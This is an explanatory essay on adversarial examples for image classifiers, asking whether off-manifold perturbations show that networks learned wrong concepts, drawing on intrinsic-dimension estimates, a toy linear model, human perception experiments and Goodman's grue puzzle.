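# Off-manifold and on-manifold adversarial examples and what they reveal about learned concepts

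## What does it mean for a perturbation to leave the data manifold?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels it, while a person would still give it the same label. For example, a neural network can label a photograph of a cat as guacamole after someone adds a pattern too faint to notice. Christian Szegedy and colleagues and, independently, Battista Biggio and colleagues demonstrated the effect in 2013.

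Most arrays of pixel values look like television static. Natural images fill only a thin part of the space of all such arrays, and researchers often picture that part as a curved surface, called the data manifold. Some adversarial examples lie on this surface, meaning that a camera or a pen could have produced them, yet the classifier gets them wrong. Most lie off it, where there is no training data and perhaps no correct class. A network's concept of a cat is the rule it uses to classify inputs as cats, including inputs it has not yet seen. An error on a possible photograph of a cat is direct evidence against that concept, but researchers disagree about whether an error off the manifold is too. Resolving this disagreement requires a measurable definition of "off the manifold", and the measurements are harder to interpret than they seem.

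### Classifiers, attacks and adversarial training

A digital image is a list of numbers. Each picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers in total. With these numbers as coordinates, the picture is a point in a 3,072-dimensional space, called the ambient space. For ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the ambient space usually has 150,528 dimensions.

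An image classifier gives every point in this space a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. Its decision boundary is the surface where the highest-scoring class changes, and it runs through the whole ambient space, including the enormous regions that contain no natural images. Training, however, uses only the training images. It adjusts the network's weights (its internal numbers) to lower the loss, which measures how badly the scores fit those images' correct labels.

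The standard attack turns this procedure around, holding the weights fixed and changing the image. Given an image x with label y and a classifier f, the attacker looks for a perturbation δ that makes the loss L as large as possible within a small budget ε:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) does this in small steps. It computes the gradient, the direction in pixel space in which the loss rises fastest, moves the image a little that way, clips any pixel change that exceeds the budget, and repeats. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, ran 40 such steps from each of five random starting points and stopped as soon as the label changed. Their budget was 0.3 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). This large budget suits simple images of letters and digits; attacks on colour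 photographs commonly allow about a tenth as much.

At each step, adversarial training finds the perturbation of each training image that most increases the loss under the current weights, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed image with its correct label. Stutz and colleagues trained on half perturbed and half clean images. This makes the network more robust, meaning that an attack with the same budget fools it less often.

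### The manifold hypothesis

A manifold is a set that looks flat up close, as the Earth's surface does to someone standing on it. Its intrinsic dimension k is the number of independent directions in which one can move while staying on it. The Earth's surface has intrinsic dimension two, though it sits in three-dimensional space. The manifold hypothesis holds that natural data lie on or near a manifold whose dimension k is far smaller than the dimension n of the ambient space. *When Scores Learn Geometry* (2025) describes the hypothesis as widely adopted, but Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* that some have doubted it.

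Pope and colleagues repeat two observations in its favour from a 2016 textbook by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues. The first is that natural images have other natural images near them. For example, slightly brightening a photograph or raising its contrast produces another photograph. The second is that pixel values drawn at random practically never form a picture. Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025) quantify the second observation in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, using a model trained to estimate the probability of any given image. They estimate that greyscale ImageNet pictures at 64 × 64 pixels make up about 10^5,180 of the 10^9,860 possible arrays of that size.

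Rarity is weak evidence for the manifold hypothesis, though. A sheet of paper takes up very little of a room and is still three-dimensional. The hypothesis also requires pixel values to constrain each other so tightly that images cannot vary in some directions. Small patches provide some evidence of this. A 3 × 3 patch has nine pixel values, but Gunnar Carlsson and colleagues found in 2008 that patches from natural images concentrate around a two-dimensional surface. *Dimension-independent rates for structured neural density estimation* (2024) cites this finding in support of the hypothesis, but also notes that pixels far apart in a photograph may be close to independent. This would be a problem for the hypothesis because values that vary independently do not form a low-dimensional surface.

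If the hypothesis holds at least roughly, the n directions in which an image x on the manifold can move divide into k tangent directions, which run along the manifold, and n − k normal directions, which run perpendicular to it. Tilting a handwritten digit slightly moves it in a tangent direction, while lighting up one pixel in the black margin moves it mostly in a normal direction. Every small perturbation is the sum of a tangent part and a normal part, and by Pythagoras' theorem their squared lengths add up to the squared length of the perturbation. A perturbation leaves the manifold to the extent that its length lies in the normal part.

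### How many dimensions do image sets have?

The split depends on k, which nobody can read off a photograph. Pope and colleagues estimated it from the distances between images. On a surface of k dimensions, the number of data points within a distance r of a given point grows in proportion to r to the power k, so the spacing of an image's nearest neighbours carries information about k. If T₁, T₂, … are the distances from an image to its first, second and later neighbours, the estimate from m neighbours is

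k ≈ 1 / [ (1/(m − 1)) · Σ log(Tₘ / Tⱼ) ], with the sum running over j from 1 to m − 1,

and an average over many images gives a figure for the whole set. With between 3 and 20 neighbours, they obtained 7 to 13 dimensions for MNIST (handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels), 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 and 26 to 43 for ImageNet.

These figures are almost certainly too low, and one of Pope and colleagues' own checks shows why. They used a generative model, a network that in this case turns a code of 128 numbers into a realistic picture. By varying only d of those numbers and freezing the rest, they could make image sets whose dimension was at most d. With 10 free numbers, the estimates for pictures of basenji dogs settled around 10. With 64 free numbers and 10,000 pictures, the estimates were between 20 and 32, and with all 128 free they did not rise at all. The estimates level off because in many dimensions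 even the nearest neighbours are far away, and it would take impossibly many images to bring them close.

Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022), in *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*, estimate the manifold's dimension k without relying on neighbouring images, which are scarce. A diffusion model is a generative network trained to remove noise from images. For any slightly noisy image, it gives an arrow pointing towards more probable images, and when the noise is faint enough, the arrow points almost straight back at the manifold. The arrows for thousands of noisy copies of one image together span the normal directions, and subtracting the number of independent normal directions from n gives k. *When Scores Learn Geometry* explains why the arrows carry so little other information. As the noise level σ shrinks, the pull towards the manifold grows like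 1/σ², while the part of the arrow that reflects which images on the manifold are more common stays the same size.

For two artificial image sets with 100 true dimensions, Stanczuk and colleagues' method estimated 100 and 98 dimensions, while the nearest-neighbour method estimated between 34 and 40. On MNIST, their method estimated 66 dimensions for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9, compared with 13 or 14 from nearest neighbours. They also trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short code and rebuild the image from it, using various code lengths. The rebuilt digits were still improving steeply at the code lengths matching the nearest-neighbour estimates, and the gains levelled off around those matching the new method's estimates.

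Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric View of Data Complexity*, also used diffusion models, but measured how fast an image's log-probability changes as the noise grows. Their average estimates of the dimension were about 130 for MNIST and 170 for Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format. It is reassuring that two methods agree on MNIST. But these figures came from a simple network design, and the automatic procedure stopped giving sensible values with the more powerful design that colour photographs require. The dimension for photographs therefore remains uncertain, quite possibly by a factor of ten. *Generalization Properties of Score-matching Diffusion Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data* (2026) calls direct estimation difficult and uses generated pictures instead, as Pope and colleagues had done.

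### Measuring the distance to the manifold

An adversarial example's distance from the manifold is the distance to its projection, the closest point on the manifold. Finding that point is easy only if we know where the manifold is, so Stutz and colleagues built a dataset, FONTS, from the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces. A program shifts, shears, scales and rotates each letter and draws it at 28 × 28 pixels. Every step of the program is differentiable, so it is possible to compute how a small change in any setting affects the image. Given an adversarial image, they could keep the letter and typeface fixed and search step by step for the settings that produced the closest image.

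Stutz and colleagues studied 4,377 adversarial examples made from images of letters. For each one, they searched for the shift, shear, scaling and rotation of the clean letter that would bring it closest in pixel space to the attacked image. The closest point was nearly always the original image. When the nearest point on a smooth surface is the starting point, the movement away from it is perpendicular to the surface, so they concluded that ordinary attacks leave the manifold in an almost orthogonal direction.

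For EMNIST, a large set of handwritten characters, no such program exists, so the team approximated the manifold locally. They found the 50 nearest neighbours of each adversarial example, then used least squares to project the example onto the flat space spanned by the lines from the original image to those neighbours. Across 3,837 examples, the distance to the manifold again roughly equalled the full length of the perturbation. This estimate is cruder, since 50 neighbours can miss directions in which handwriting really varies, or include differences that no small change of the pen would produce. It did, however, correctly place adversarial images made by searching over a generative model's codes, which keeps them on the manifold, clearly closer to it than ordinary ones.

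On EMNIST, we can also argue without a projection that some perturbations leave the data manifold. Some background pixels have the same value in every image of the set, so an attack that changes one of them produces an image with zero probability under the data.

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, used another method of measurement, based on an autoencoder. The autoencoder's outputs form a surface made of flat pieces, and the piece around a given image serves as the local manifold. This method extends to colour photographs, but it relies on the autoencoder having captured the directions that matter.

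Stutz, Hein and Schiele, in *Supplementary Material for Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, give a theoretical reason to expect attacks perpendicular to the manifold. If training makes the loss constant and close to zero everywhere on the manifold near x, the gradient of the loss has no tangent part, so an attack that follows the gradient starts perpendicular to the manifold. This assumption is strong, because it implies that an on-manifold attack would find no errors near x. Even if the gradient were exactly perpendicular, the perturbation need not be, because a per-pixel budget clips large entries and lets small ones grow, which changes the perturbation's direction.

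### What chance alone predicts

Whether "almost orthogonal" is a discovery depends on how close to orthogonal a perturbation unrelated to the manifold would be, which can be calculated exactly.

A random direction in n dimensions is a vector u of length 1 with no preferred orientation. We can choose the coordinate axes so that the first k run along the manifold at x and the other n − k run perpendicular to it. The squares of u's n coordinates add up to 1, so by symmetry each square has an average value of 1/n. The squared length of u's tangent part is the sum of the first k squares, which on average is k/n, so the tangent part has a length of about √(k/n).

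For a CIFAR-10 image, n is 3,072. Let k be 128, the number of entries in the code of Pope and colleagues' generator. Then k/n is about 0.042 and its square root is about 0.20. A random perturbation of length 1 has a tangent part of length 0.20 and a normal part of length 0.98, so about 96% of its squared length lies off the manifold. Individual perturbations vary little from this average because there are so many dimensions, and about 95% of random directions have a tangent part between 0.18 and 0.23. The result also does not depend on the shape of the noise. The average tangent share is the same when a coin toss decides whether each pixel value goes up or down by a fixed amount, a pattern similar to what an attack with a per-pixel budget produces.

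The same formula applies to the other cases.

| Case | Pixel values (n) | Manifold dimension (k) | Tangent part of a random unit vector | Squared length off the manifold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FONTS, six transformation settings | 784 | 6 | 0.09 | 99.2% |
| EMNIST, span of 50 neighbours | 784 | 50 | 0.25 | 93.6% |
| MNIST, diffusion estimate for the digit 9 | 784 | 152 | 0.44 | 80.6% |
| CIFAR-10, highest nearest-neighbour estimate | 3,072 | 26 | 0.09 | 99.2% |
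| CIFAR-10, 128 dimensions | 3,072 | 128 | 0.20 | 95.8% |
| ImageNet, highest nearest-neighbour estimate | 150,528 | 43 | 0.02 | 99.97% |

The FONTS row affects how to read Stutz and colleagues' result. Their search could vary six settings: two for position, two for shear, one for size and one for rotation. Random noise added to a FONTS letter would therefore move it away from the manifold by about 99.6% of the noise's length, and the noisy letter would project almost exactly onto the original. A perfectly perpendicular attack would give 100%, which is too close to distinguish from random noise in a histogram of distances. On EMNIST, random noise would give about 97%, which is also hard to distinguish from 100%.

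The measurements are sound, and ordinary adversarial examples do leave the manifold. But the measurements cannot show that attacks favor the perpendicular direction, or that being perpendicular is what makes a perturbation adversarial. Random noise is just as perpendicular, and noise of the same size usually doesn't change the predicted label. Shamir and colleagues explain in an appendix that random noise is mainly orthogonal to the manifold because most input dimensions are off-manifold.

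To show that attacks differ from random perturbations, one has to compare the tangent share of real attacks with k/n. A share well below k/n would mean that attacks lie along the manifold less than chance predicts, as the argument from a flat loss implies. A share above k/n would mean that they lie along it more than chance predicts, even if they still looked nearly perpendicular. The ratios of on-manifold to off-manifold length that Shamir and colleagues measured need the same comparison. The result also depends on the estimate of k. If the manifold of handwritten nines has 152 dimensions, chance puts almost a fifth of a perturbation's squared length along it, so a truly perpendicular attack would stand out. If k is 13, chance puts less than 2% there, and such an attack would be hard to distinguish from a random perturbation.

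The search on FONTS held the typeface fixed, so a perturbation that thickened a stroke the way another typeface does would have counted as off the manifold, even though the altered letter might look natural. Any measured distance from the manifold is a distance from someone's model of it, and under a narrower model, more changes count as departures.

### Real photographs have a thick manifold

FONTS letters come from a program that adds no lens distortion or compression artefacts, but photographs can contain both. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) call deciding whether a point is on or off the manifold "incredibly hard for natural images", because different lenses corrupt an image in different ways and compression leaves artefacts. A perturbation that resembles compression artefacts may therefore lie on the manifold of compressed photographs.

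Sensor noise raises the same problem more sharply, because it disturbs each pixel more or less independently and so moves an image in every direction at once. Suppose a scene has an ideal, noiseless picture on a smooth manifold, and the camera shifts each of 3,072 values by about one grey level out of 255. By the same calculation as before, the photograph then sits about 0.21 from the manifold. Every photograph taken with that camera sits at about that distance, so the real data form a shell around the ideal surface, or a thick layer if the amount of noise varies. An adversarial perturbation of the same length moves a clean picture no further from the manifold than the camera does. It differs from noise in its direction, which the attacker chose, and distance from the manifold does not measure that difference.

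Noise raises the measured dimension. When Pope and colleagues added random noise along 2,560 directions to CIFAR-10, their estimates rose from at most 21 to between 136 and 197. In *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models*, Font-Quer Roset, Mohan and Scaife (2025) found much higher values for images of radio galaxies than earlier work had reported for natural images. They suggest noise in the radio data as a possible cause, but found no strong link between noise level and dimension among the radio images.

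Perhaps the dimension of a real image set is simply not one number. Kamkari and colleagues illustrate this with a ring-shaped tube, like the surface of a doughnut. From close up it is a surface of two dimensions. From far enough away the thickness of the tube disappears and what remains is a circle, which has one. Guth and colleagues made the idea precise for photographs. Take an image x, add noise of variance t to get a noisy version y, and let the best possible denoiser guess the original. The denoiser can remove noise that points off the manifold, because no natural image lies there. It cannot remove noise that points along the manifold, because the shifted picture would be just as plausible. The error that survives therefore counts the tangent directions at that scale:

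effective dimension at scale t = (average squared error of the denoiser) / t.

They computed this for 64 × 64 greyscale ImageNet pictures, where the ambient space has 4,096 dimensions. At every noise variance between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻², the local dimensions of different pictures spanned almost the whole possible range. Pictures of a small object on a blank background had low-dimensional surroundings even at very fine scales, while those full of dense texture had surroundings of nearly full dimension even at coarse ones. Guth and colleagues estimate that the results are unreliable below a variance of about 10⁻⁵, because pixel values come in 256 steps. An attack that moves every pixel value by 8 grey levels out of 255, a common limit for colour photographs, has a mean square of about 10⁻³, well inside the reliable range. On any reasonable reading, such a perturbation moves a picture of a bird against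 a white sky off the manifold. It may not do so for a picture of gravel, because at that scale nearly every direction leads to another plausible picture of gravel.

Guth and colleagues take their results as a challenge to simple versions of the manifold hypothesis. In practice, researchers have tended to keep the idea of a manifold but treat its boundary as gradual. *DRIFT* (2026), a method for detecting AI-generated images, is typical. It treats mild image processing as movement along the manifold, and pixelation, aggressive resampling and strong blur as movement mostly away from it. The distinction depends on severity, and the geometry does not determine how much blur is too much for an image to count as a photograph.

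The manifold's edge also depends on the network's training data. Kindermans and Staats describe training with added Gaussian noise as inflating the manifold. Each training image becomes a small cloud of correctly labelled images, so a perturbation that once led to a region without training data now ends up among training data. For that network, the same perturbation is no longer off the manifold, or is much less so.

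## Is a concept defined off the manifold?

In the best-known adversarial example, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda. A network that had labelled the original correctly labelled the altered photograph a gibbon, with 99.3% confidence, though people still see a panda. This might suggest that the network and people have different concepts of a panda. The reading-group notes *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* (2014) drew this conclusion in a single step but called it speculative. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) argued without that caveat that networks and the human visual system must process images in substantially different ways, because adversarial examples are known only for networks.

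One objection would stop this inference at the start. It has three premises:

1. Training data fix a network's concept only on the data manifold, because every training image lies there.
2. Ordinary adversarial examples lie off the manifold.
3. Where nothing has fixed a concept, no answer can violate it.

If all three hold, the answer "gibbon" violates no concept that the network learned, so it cannot show that the network learned the wrong one. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (Zack M. Davis, 2024), a LessWrong post, compares the situation to a program written in a hurry to pass a set of tests. The program will have bugs wherever the tests did not reach, and one can blame either the program or the tests for them.

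The second premise is mostly right, but it fails for noisy or densely textured photographs, which have plausible neighbours in nearly every direction. The other two premises depend on whether the concept is fixed by the training data, by the wider distribution of images that the data come from, or by human judgement. These options lead to different conclusions about the same perturbed panda.

The network scores every possible input, even static, so its rule covers all inputs and its outputs always follow that rule. An output is an error only when it conflicts with some standard outside the network. The objection therefore depends on whether such a standard exists off the manifold, and on whether what the network learned affects its outputs there.

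### What the training data leave open

A small example shows how training can leave a classifier's behaviour off the manifold entirely to chance. Suppose each input consists of one informative number x, which is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and a list u of 3,000 further numbers, which are 0 in every training example. All the data then lie on the line along x, and the 3,000 coordinates of u are the directions off it. A linear classifier computes

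f = x + w·u = x + w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + w₃₀₀₀u₃₀₀₀

and picks the first class when f is positive. Training changes each weight in proportion to the gradient of the loss L, which by the chain rule is

∂L/∂wᵢ = (∂L/∂f) · uᵢ.

Since uᵢ is always 0, this gradient is always 0, whatever the loss, so the weights w keep their random starting values. In this example, each weight started at 0.1 or −0.1.

This classifier makes no mistakes on its data. To flip its answer at x = 1, an attacker must lower f from 1 to 0, and the shortest way to do that by changing only u is to move directly against w. The length of w is 0.1 × √3,000, or about 5.5, so a step of length 1/5.5 ≈ 0.18 is enough. Each coordinate changes by only 1/(3,000 × 0.1) ≈ 0.0033. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is less than one grey level, which is 0.0039. Along the line of the data, flipping the answer takes a step of length 1. Random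 noise of length 0.18 typically shifts f by about 0.018, a fifty-fifth of the shift needed.

If the attacker may also change x, about 97% of the best attack's squared length is off the line, so the attack looks almost perpendicular to it. But its tangent part is still 0.18 of its length, ten times what chance predicts for one direction in 3,001. An attack can therefore depend almost wholly on leftover weights and still lie along the manifold more than random noise does.

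The starting weights in this example are larger than usual. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) uses a standard scheme in which a starting weight for 3,000 inputs would typically be about 0.018. The flip would then take a step of length 1, or about six grey levels per coordinate if every coordinate moves equally. That is no longer invisible, but still within the eight grey levels that attacks on colour photographs commonly allow.

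Melamed and colleagues proved that the same thing happens in networks with one hidden layer. Each hidden neuron takes a weighted sum of the inputs and passes it on if it is positive. Every training update to a neuron's weights is a multiple of some training image, so if all the images lie in a flat subspace, the part of the weights perpendicular to that subspace never changes. With d inputs, ℓ of them perpendicular to the data, and k of the m hidden neurons active, the network's gradient in the perpendicular directions is very probably at least

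√(kℓ / 2md).

When half the neurons are active and nearly all directions lie off the subspace, this value is about 0.5, so the output changes steeply in directions in which the data don't vary. A second theorem shows that a short perturbation perpendicular to the subspace flips the label, and that the same perturbation works for many inputs.

The second theorem needs ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1)·log(m²d), which limits the network to at most eight hidden neurons for images of CIFAR-10 size. Both theorems also assume that the data lie in a flat subspace. A curved manifold of a few dozen dimensions can bend through hundreds of others, and training then has some effect on the weights in all of them. Melamed and colleagues report that the best-fitting flat subspace for CIFAR-10 needs 216 dimensions to capture 95% of the variance, with the remaining 5% spread over the other dimensions. The proof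 establishes that leftover weights can cause adversarial examples, but not how much they contribute to the problem in a real image classifier.

Even in the toy example, the first premise is only half right, because the training procedure can determine a network's behaviour off the manifold where the data do not. The data leave w undetermined, but engineers often add a penalty on large weights, known as L2 regularisation, which shrinks every weight a little at each step. Nothing in the data counteracts this for w, so w goes to zero and the weakness disappears. Melamed and colleagues prove that a large enough penalty, or smaller starting weights, also makes their networks more robust in the perpendicular directions.

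The premise may also imply that concepts are undefined on the manifold. A finite set of training images does not strictly determine the label of any other image, on the manifold or off it, because some function fits all the training labels and gives the new image any label you choose. If that made the concept undefined, a network could not be wrong about a new photograph of a panda. A defender of the objection has to say that training constrains a network well in the directions in which the training images vary, and badly or not at all in other directions. That is plausible, but it means a concept can be more or less defined.

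Leftover weights also fail to explain why perturbations often fool real networks that had no part in making them. If leftover weights were the cause, two networks with independent starting weights would have unrelated weaknesses. In the toy example, the perturbation that flips one classifier shifts the other by only about 0.018, in a random direction. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, made perturbations of two grey levels with one group of networks and tested them on another network. In comparisons between two altered versions of a picture, that network's output favoured the class the perturbation was meant to suggest in 85.3% of cases. Davis finds it unlikely that different programs, each written in a hurry, would have the same bug. A commenter under the post doubted this, since people solving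 the same programming puzzle often do make the same mistake. That objection has some force for networks that share training data and much of their design. Either way, the shared weakness must come from something the networks have in common, which rules out independent random starting weights. One candidate is patterns that predict the class in natural images but that people cannot see.

### What the distribution of images fixes

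In statistics, the correct label for an image x is a matter of probability: among all the images x that nature and cameras produce, how many show a panda? In symbols,

p(panda | x) = p(x and panda) / p(x).

If x never occurs, this ratio is 0/0 and has no value. One example is an EMNIST character with a change to a background pixel that is constant throughout the data. Kindermans and Staats, working with synthetic drawings of curves, accept that the true boundary between classes is not defined in pixel space, so they measure a drawing's distance from it in the space of the codes that generate the drawings.

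Calling the network wrong at such a point therefore requires an extra rule. Melamed and colleagues supply one when they call a label change off the subspace unwanted, because a perpendicular step takes the input further from every real example of both classes and so gives no reason to switch. This amounts to giving each point off the manifold the label of the nearest point on it. The rule is sensible, but it does not come from the distribution.

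Camera noise makes the extra rule unnecessary. Return to the toy example and let the sensor add independent Gaussian noise of size s to every coordinate, including all 3,000 coordinates of u. Every point now has some probability, however small, and if the classes are equally common, the odds between them are

log [ p(+1 | x, u) / p(−1 | x, u) ] = 2x / s².

The coordinates of u don't affect the correct label, because the noise in them is the same for both classes. Under this distribution, the attacked input, at x = 1 with 0.0033 added to or subtracted from each coordinate of u, therefore has a definite correct label, +1, and the classifier gets it wrong. With noise of one grey level, ordinary inputs sit about 0.21 from the line, so the attacked input, at 0.18, is no further out than usual.

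Training would hardly correct it, though. Noise of one grey level changes a score of 1 by about 0.02, which barely affects the loss, so training barely adjusts w in response. The distribution can therefore determine the correct label of a perturbed image even though training on samples from it does almost nothing to make a network get that label right. What the training data constrain in the network is not enough to establish what the correct label is.

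The formula still returns a number far from the manifold, but the number means little. The class it assigns to an array of pure static depends on the far tail of the noise distribution, where no camera has ever produced an image and a slightly different noise model would give different odds. The distribution determines labels only in a layer around the manifold, and any label farther out is an extrapolation.

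### What people make of perturbed images

People label the perturbed panda without hesitation and agree on the label. The definition of an adversarial example relies on this. Anyone who holds that the perturbed picture has no correct label has to explain why people are still confident and agree.

*Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) describes a drawback of taking human judgement as the standard. If the correct label is whatever people see, an adversarial example for people is impossible by definition, because a change that altered their answer would also alter the correct answer. This is less of a problem if the standard is what people say after a good look, since a viewer who mistakes a dog for a cat in a brief glimpse can correct the mistake a few seconds later.

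Human concepts extend fairly far off the manifold. Davis reports an experiment by Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo in which random perturbations of length 30 had no effect on people's judgements of ImageNet pictures. For a picture of 224 × 224 pixels, that is about 20 grey levels per colour value. The typical distance between two ImageNet pictures is about 130. A random perturbation of an ImageNet picture lies almost wholly off the manifold, so these people were labelling points well away from it without trouble. The same team could change people's answers with perturbations of that length in carefully chosen directions, so the concepts extend less far in some directions than in others.

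Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, raise the possibility that people still recognise the panda only because they cannot see the change. The perturbation is often too small to alter any pixel as a monitor displays it, so the limits of the eye or the screen may explain people's answers better than their concept of a panda does. This is right for the faintest perturbations, and it weakens the inference from the panda that people and models have different concepts. It does not explain why people also discount noise of 20 grey levels, which they can plainly see as grain.

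Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, also reject eyesight as the main explanation. One of their reasons is that networks fail when an object's colour or pose changes, even though anyone can see the change. That is a good reason to think that networks and people differ, but it doesn't help settle the dispute about off-manifold errors, because a photograph of an object in an odd pose still lies on the manifold.

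#### Small perturbations do influence people slightly

Veerabadran and colleagues looked for effects of adversarial perturbations on people that ordinary labelling would not reveal. In their first experiment, 38 people saw a picture very briefly, followed by a distracting pattern, and chose between its true class and the class the perturbation was meant to suggest. The perturbations were large, up to 32 grey levels. As a control, the team turned the perturbation upside down before adding it, which keeps its size and texture but mostly destroys its effect on networks. The real perturbations raised the error rate by between 4 and 9 percentage points more than the control did.

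Part of that effect might come from the perturbation covering up useful details, so the later experiments limited it to at most 16 grey levels and set no time limit. In one of them, 389 people saw two versions of the same picture side by side, such as an omelette perturbed towards "cat" and the same omelette perturbed towards "truck". They were asked in some blocks of trials which version looked more like a cat, and in others which looked more like a truck. They tended to pick the version perturbed towards the category in the question. Because the pair was the same under both questions, they cannot simply have been picking the sharper or the more distorted image.

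The perturbations do influence people's choices, but the effect is very small. At two grey levels, people followed the perturbation on 52% of trials, where guessing gives 50%. The network followed it in 85.3% of cases, about eighteen times as far from chance. When people had to label a single perturbed image, they made few errors even at 16 grey levels. Many viewers also had to choose the more cat-like of two omelettes, a question that Veerabadran and colleagues themselves describe as seemingly nonsensical. Under the strict definition in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, these images are not adversarial examples for people, because nobody mistakes the omelette for a cat.

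Both parts of the result bear on whether the concept is defined off the manifold. People consistently agree on the label of the perturbed picture, so a standard exists there. The perturbation also gives them a faint hint of the class it suggests to networks, whereas a leftover weight in the toy example would mean nothing to them.

#### Nonsense patterns and static

Zhou and Firestone tested images much further from the manifold. They took images from five published adversarial sets and ran eight experiments, mostly with 200 people each. Several used "fooling" images, which look like patterns of stripes and blobs or like television static, but which a network confidently labels as familiar objects. Participants were told that a machine had named each image, and they had to guess the name. When they chose between the network's label and a random alternative, 98% of them picked the network's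 label more often than chance. When they chose from 48 labels, 88% did.

Dujmović and colleagues pointed out that these percentages count the people who matched the machine more often than chance, not the answers that matched. With 48 images and 48 labels, chance predicts one match, so a participant with two counts as agreeing with the machine. By this measure, about 45% of participants guessing at random would agree with it. Averaging over all answers gives lower agreement.

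| Images and choices in Zhou and Firestone's experiments | Chance | Average agreement with the network |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns, network's label or a random one | 50% | 74% |
| Patterns, network's first or second choice | 50% | 62% |
| Patterns, 48 labels | 2% | 10% |
| Static, eight images to match to a label | 12.5% | 29% |
| Perturbed digits, original digit excluded | 11% | 16% |
| Photographs with a perturbed corner, two labels | 50% | 73% |
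| Rendered objects with a perturbed surface, two labels | 50% | 60% |

None of the 335 people who chose among 48 labels agreed with the network on as many as half of the images. Dujmović and colleagues also tested whether agreement depended on which labels people were offered. For images such as a glowing orange curve that the network called a volcano, people agreed with the network about 50% of the time when the alternatives were random. Agreement fell to 28.5%, where chance was 25%, when the alternatives looked similar, such as a table lamp or a lighter for the volcano. So people had mostly been ruling out labels by colour and rough shape. For new static images made with a standard method, agreement was at chance on every image. The last experiment used images that at least nine of ten networks labelled alike. Two networks agreed on these more than 90% of the time, while a network and a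 person agreed about 10% of the time.

People therefore have no settled view on whether a patch of static is more like a robin or a centipede, but they can tell that it isn't a robin. Zhou and Firestone draw a related distinction between looking like something and looking to be that thing. A cloud, for example, can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one. Most image classifiers can't express this difference because they must spread their confidence over a fixed list of classes. So the human concept of a robin is defined on static, and it excludes the image. But people have no defined way to choose between the classes on the list, which is what the network has to do.

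### Sets, abilities and artefacts

Some of the disagreement comes from different ideas of what a concept is. On one view, a concept is the set of things that fall under it. Davis writes in this spirit that a network may have learned "a squiggly alien set in imagespace" that contains obvious non-birds and leaves out obvious birds. If a concept is a set of pixel arrays, it either includes or excludes every possible array, whether or not that array lies on the manifold.

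Taken literally, this view gives strange results. Natural images make up a tiny fraction of all possible pixel arrays, so a network could mislabel every real bird and still have nearly the right set if it agreed with people about static. The inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class form a measurable set, but comparing that set with a human concept requires deciding which members matter. Weighting them by how often they occur would make the comparison depend on the data distribution again, so the objection would still apply.

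On another view, to have a concept is to be able to sort new cases. This fits ordinary practice better, since we credit a child with the concept of a dog when she can pick out dogs she has never seen. The philosopher Nelson Goodman's "grue" example shows why new cases matter. Something is grue if it is green before some future time t and blue afterwards. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits both concepts equally, but they lead to different predictions about emeralds after t. Similarly, the classifier with leftover weights and the one with w = 0 agree on all the data but disagree elsewhere.

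Goodman's case counts against the third premise. Two concepts can differ even when the evidence does not decide between them, and someone who has learned "grue" has got something wrong even if no emerald examined before t could reveal the mistake. Goodman thought "green" was the right choice because of the words we are used to. Willard Quine answered that evolution had shaped us to notice similarities that helped our ancestors survive. On either account, the preference for "green" comes from outside the examples. Such preferences also explain how people can have a settled label for a perturbed panda that no training set contained.

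*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) uses Goodman's puzzle to question whether the human answer should always count as correct. A network might detect properties that people cannot perceive but that still predict the class, much as birds with four kinds of colour receptor see real differences in plumage that people miss. Before siding with the people who call an adversarial image a panda, one would want to know whether the network has found such a property.

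Buckner argues that besides signal and noise there are artefacts, patterns that arise from the interaction between the data and the way a system processes them. A lens flare in a photograph shows where the sun is, but the flare is not part of the scene. Buckner used to cycle through a German forest where sunlight flickering between the trees brought on a migraine aura. At the time, Buckner's aura predicted the forest perfectly, but it was not a feature of the forest. If a network's "gibbon" label rests on an artefact, the network has misinterpreted an informative pattern, much as a person would by taking a lens flare for an object in the scene.

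Off-manifold errors could therefore come from noise, signal or artefacts, and each source has different implications for concepts. The leftover weights of the toy example are noise, since they predict nothing. Patterns that other networks share could be signal or artefact. To tell which, Buckner proposes tracing which design choices produce which patterns, checking whether different methods find the same ones, and testing whether intervening on a pattern has real effects. Veerabadran and colleagues provide a small instance of the second check. They made perturbations with two very different network designs, one that analyses an image through small local filters and one that compares all parts of it at once, and both kinds of perturbation biased people in the predicted direction. The patterns are therefore less likely to be a by-product of one design, though networks trained on the same photographs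 could still share an artefact.

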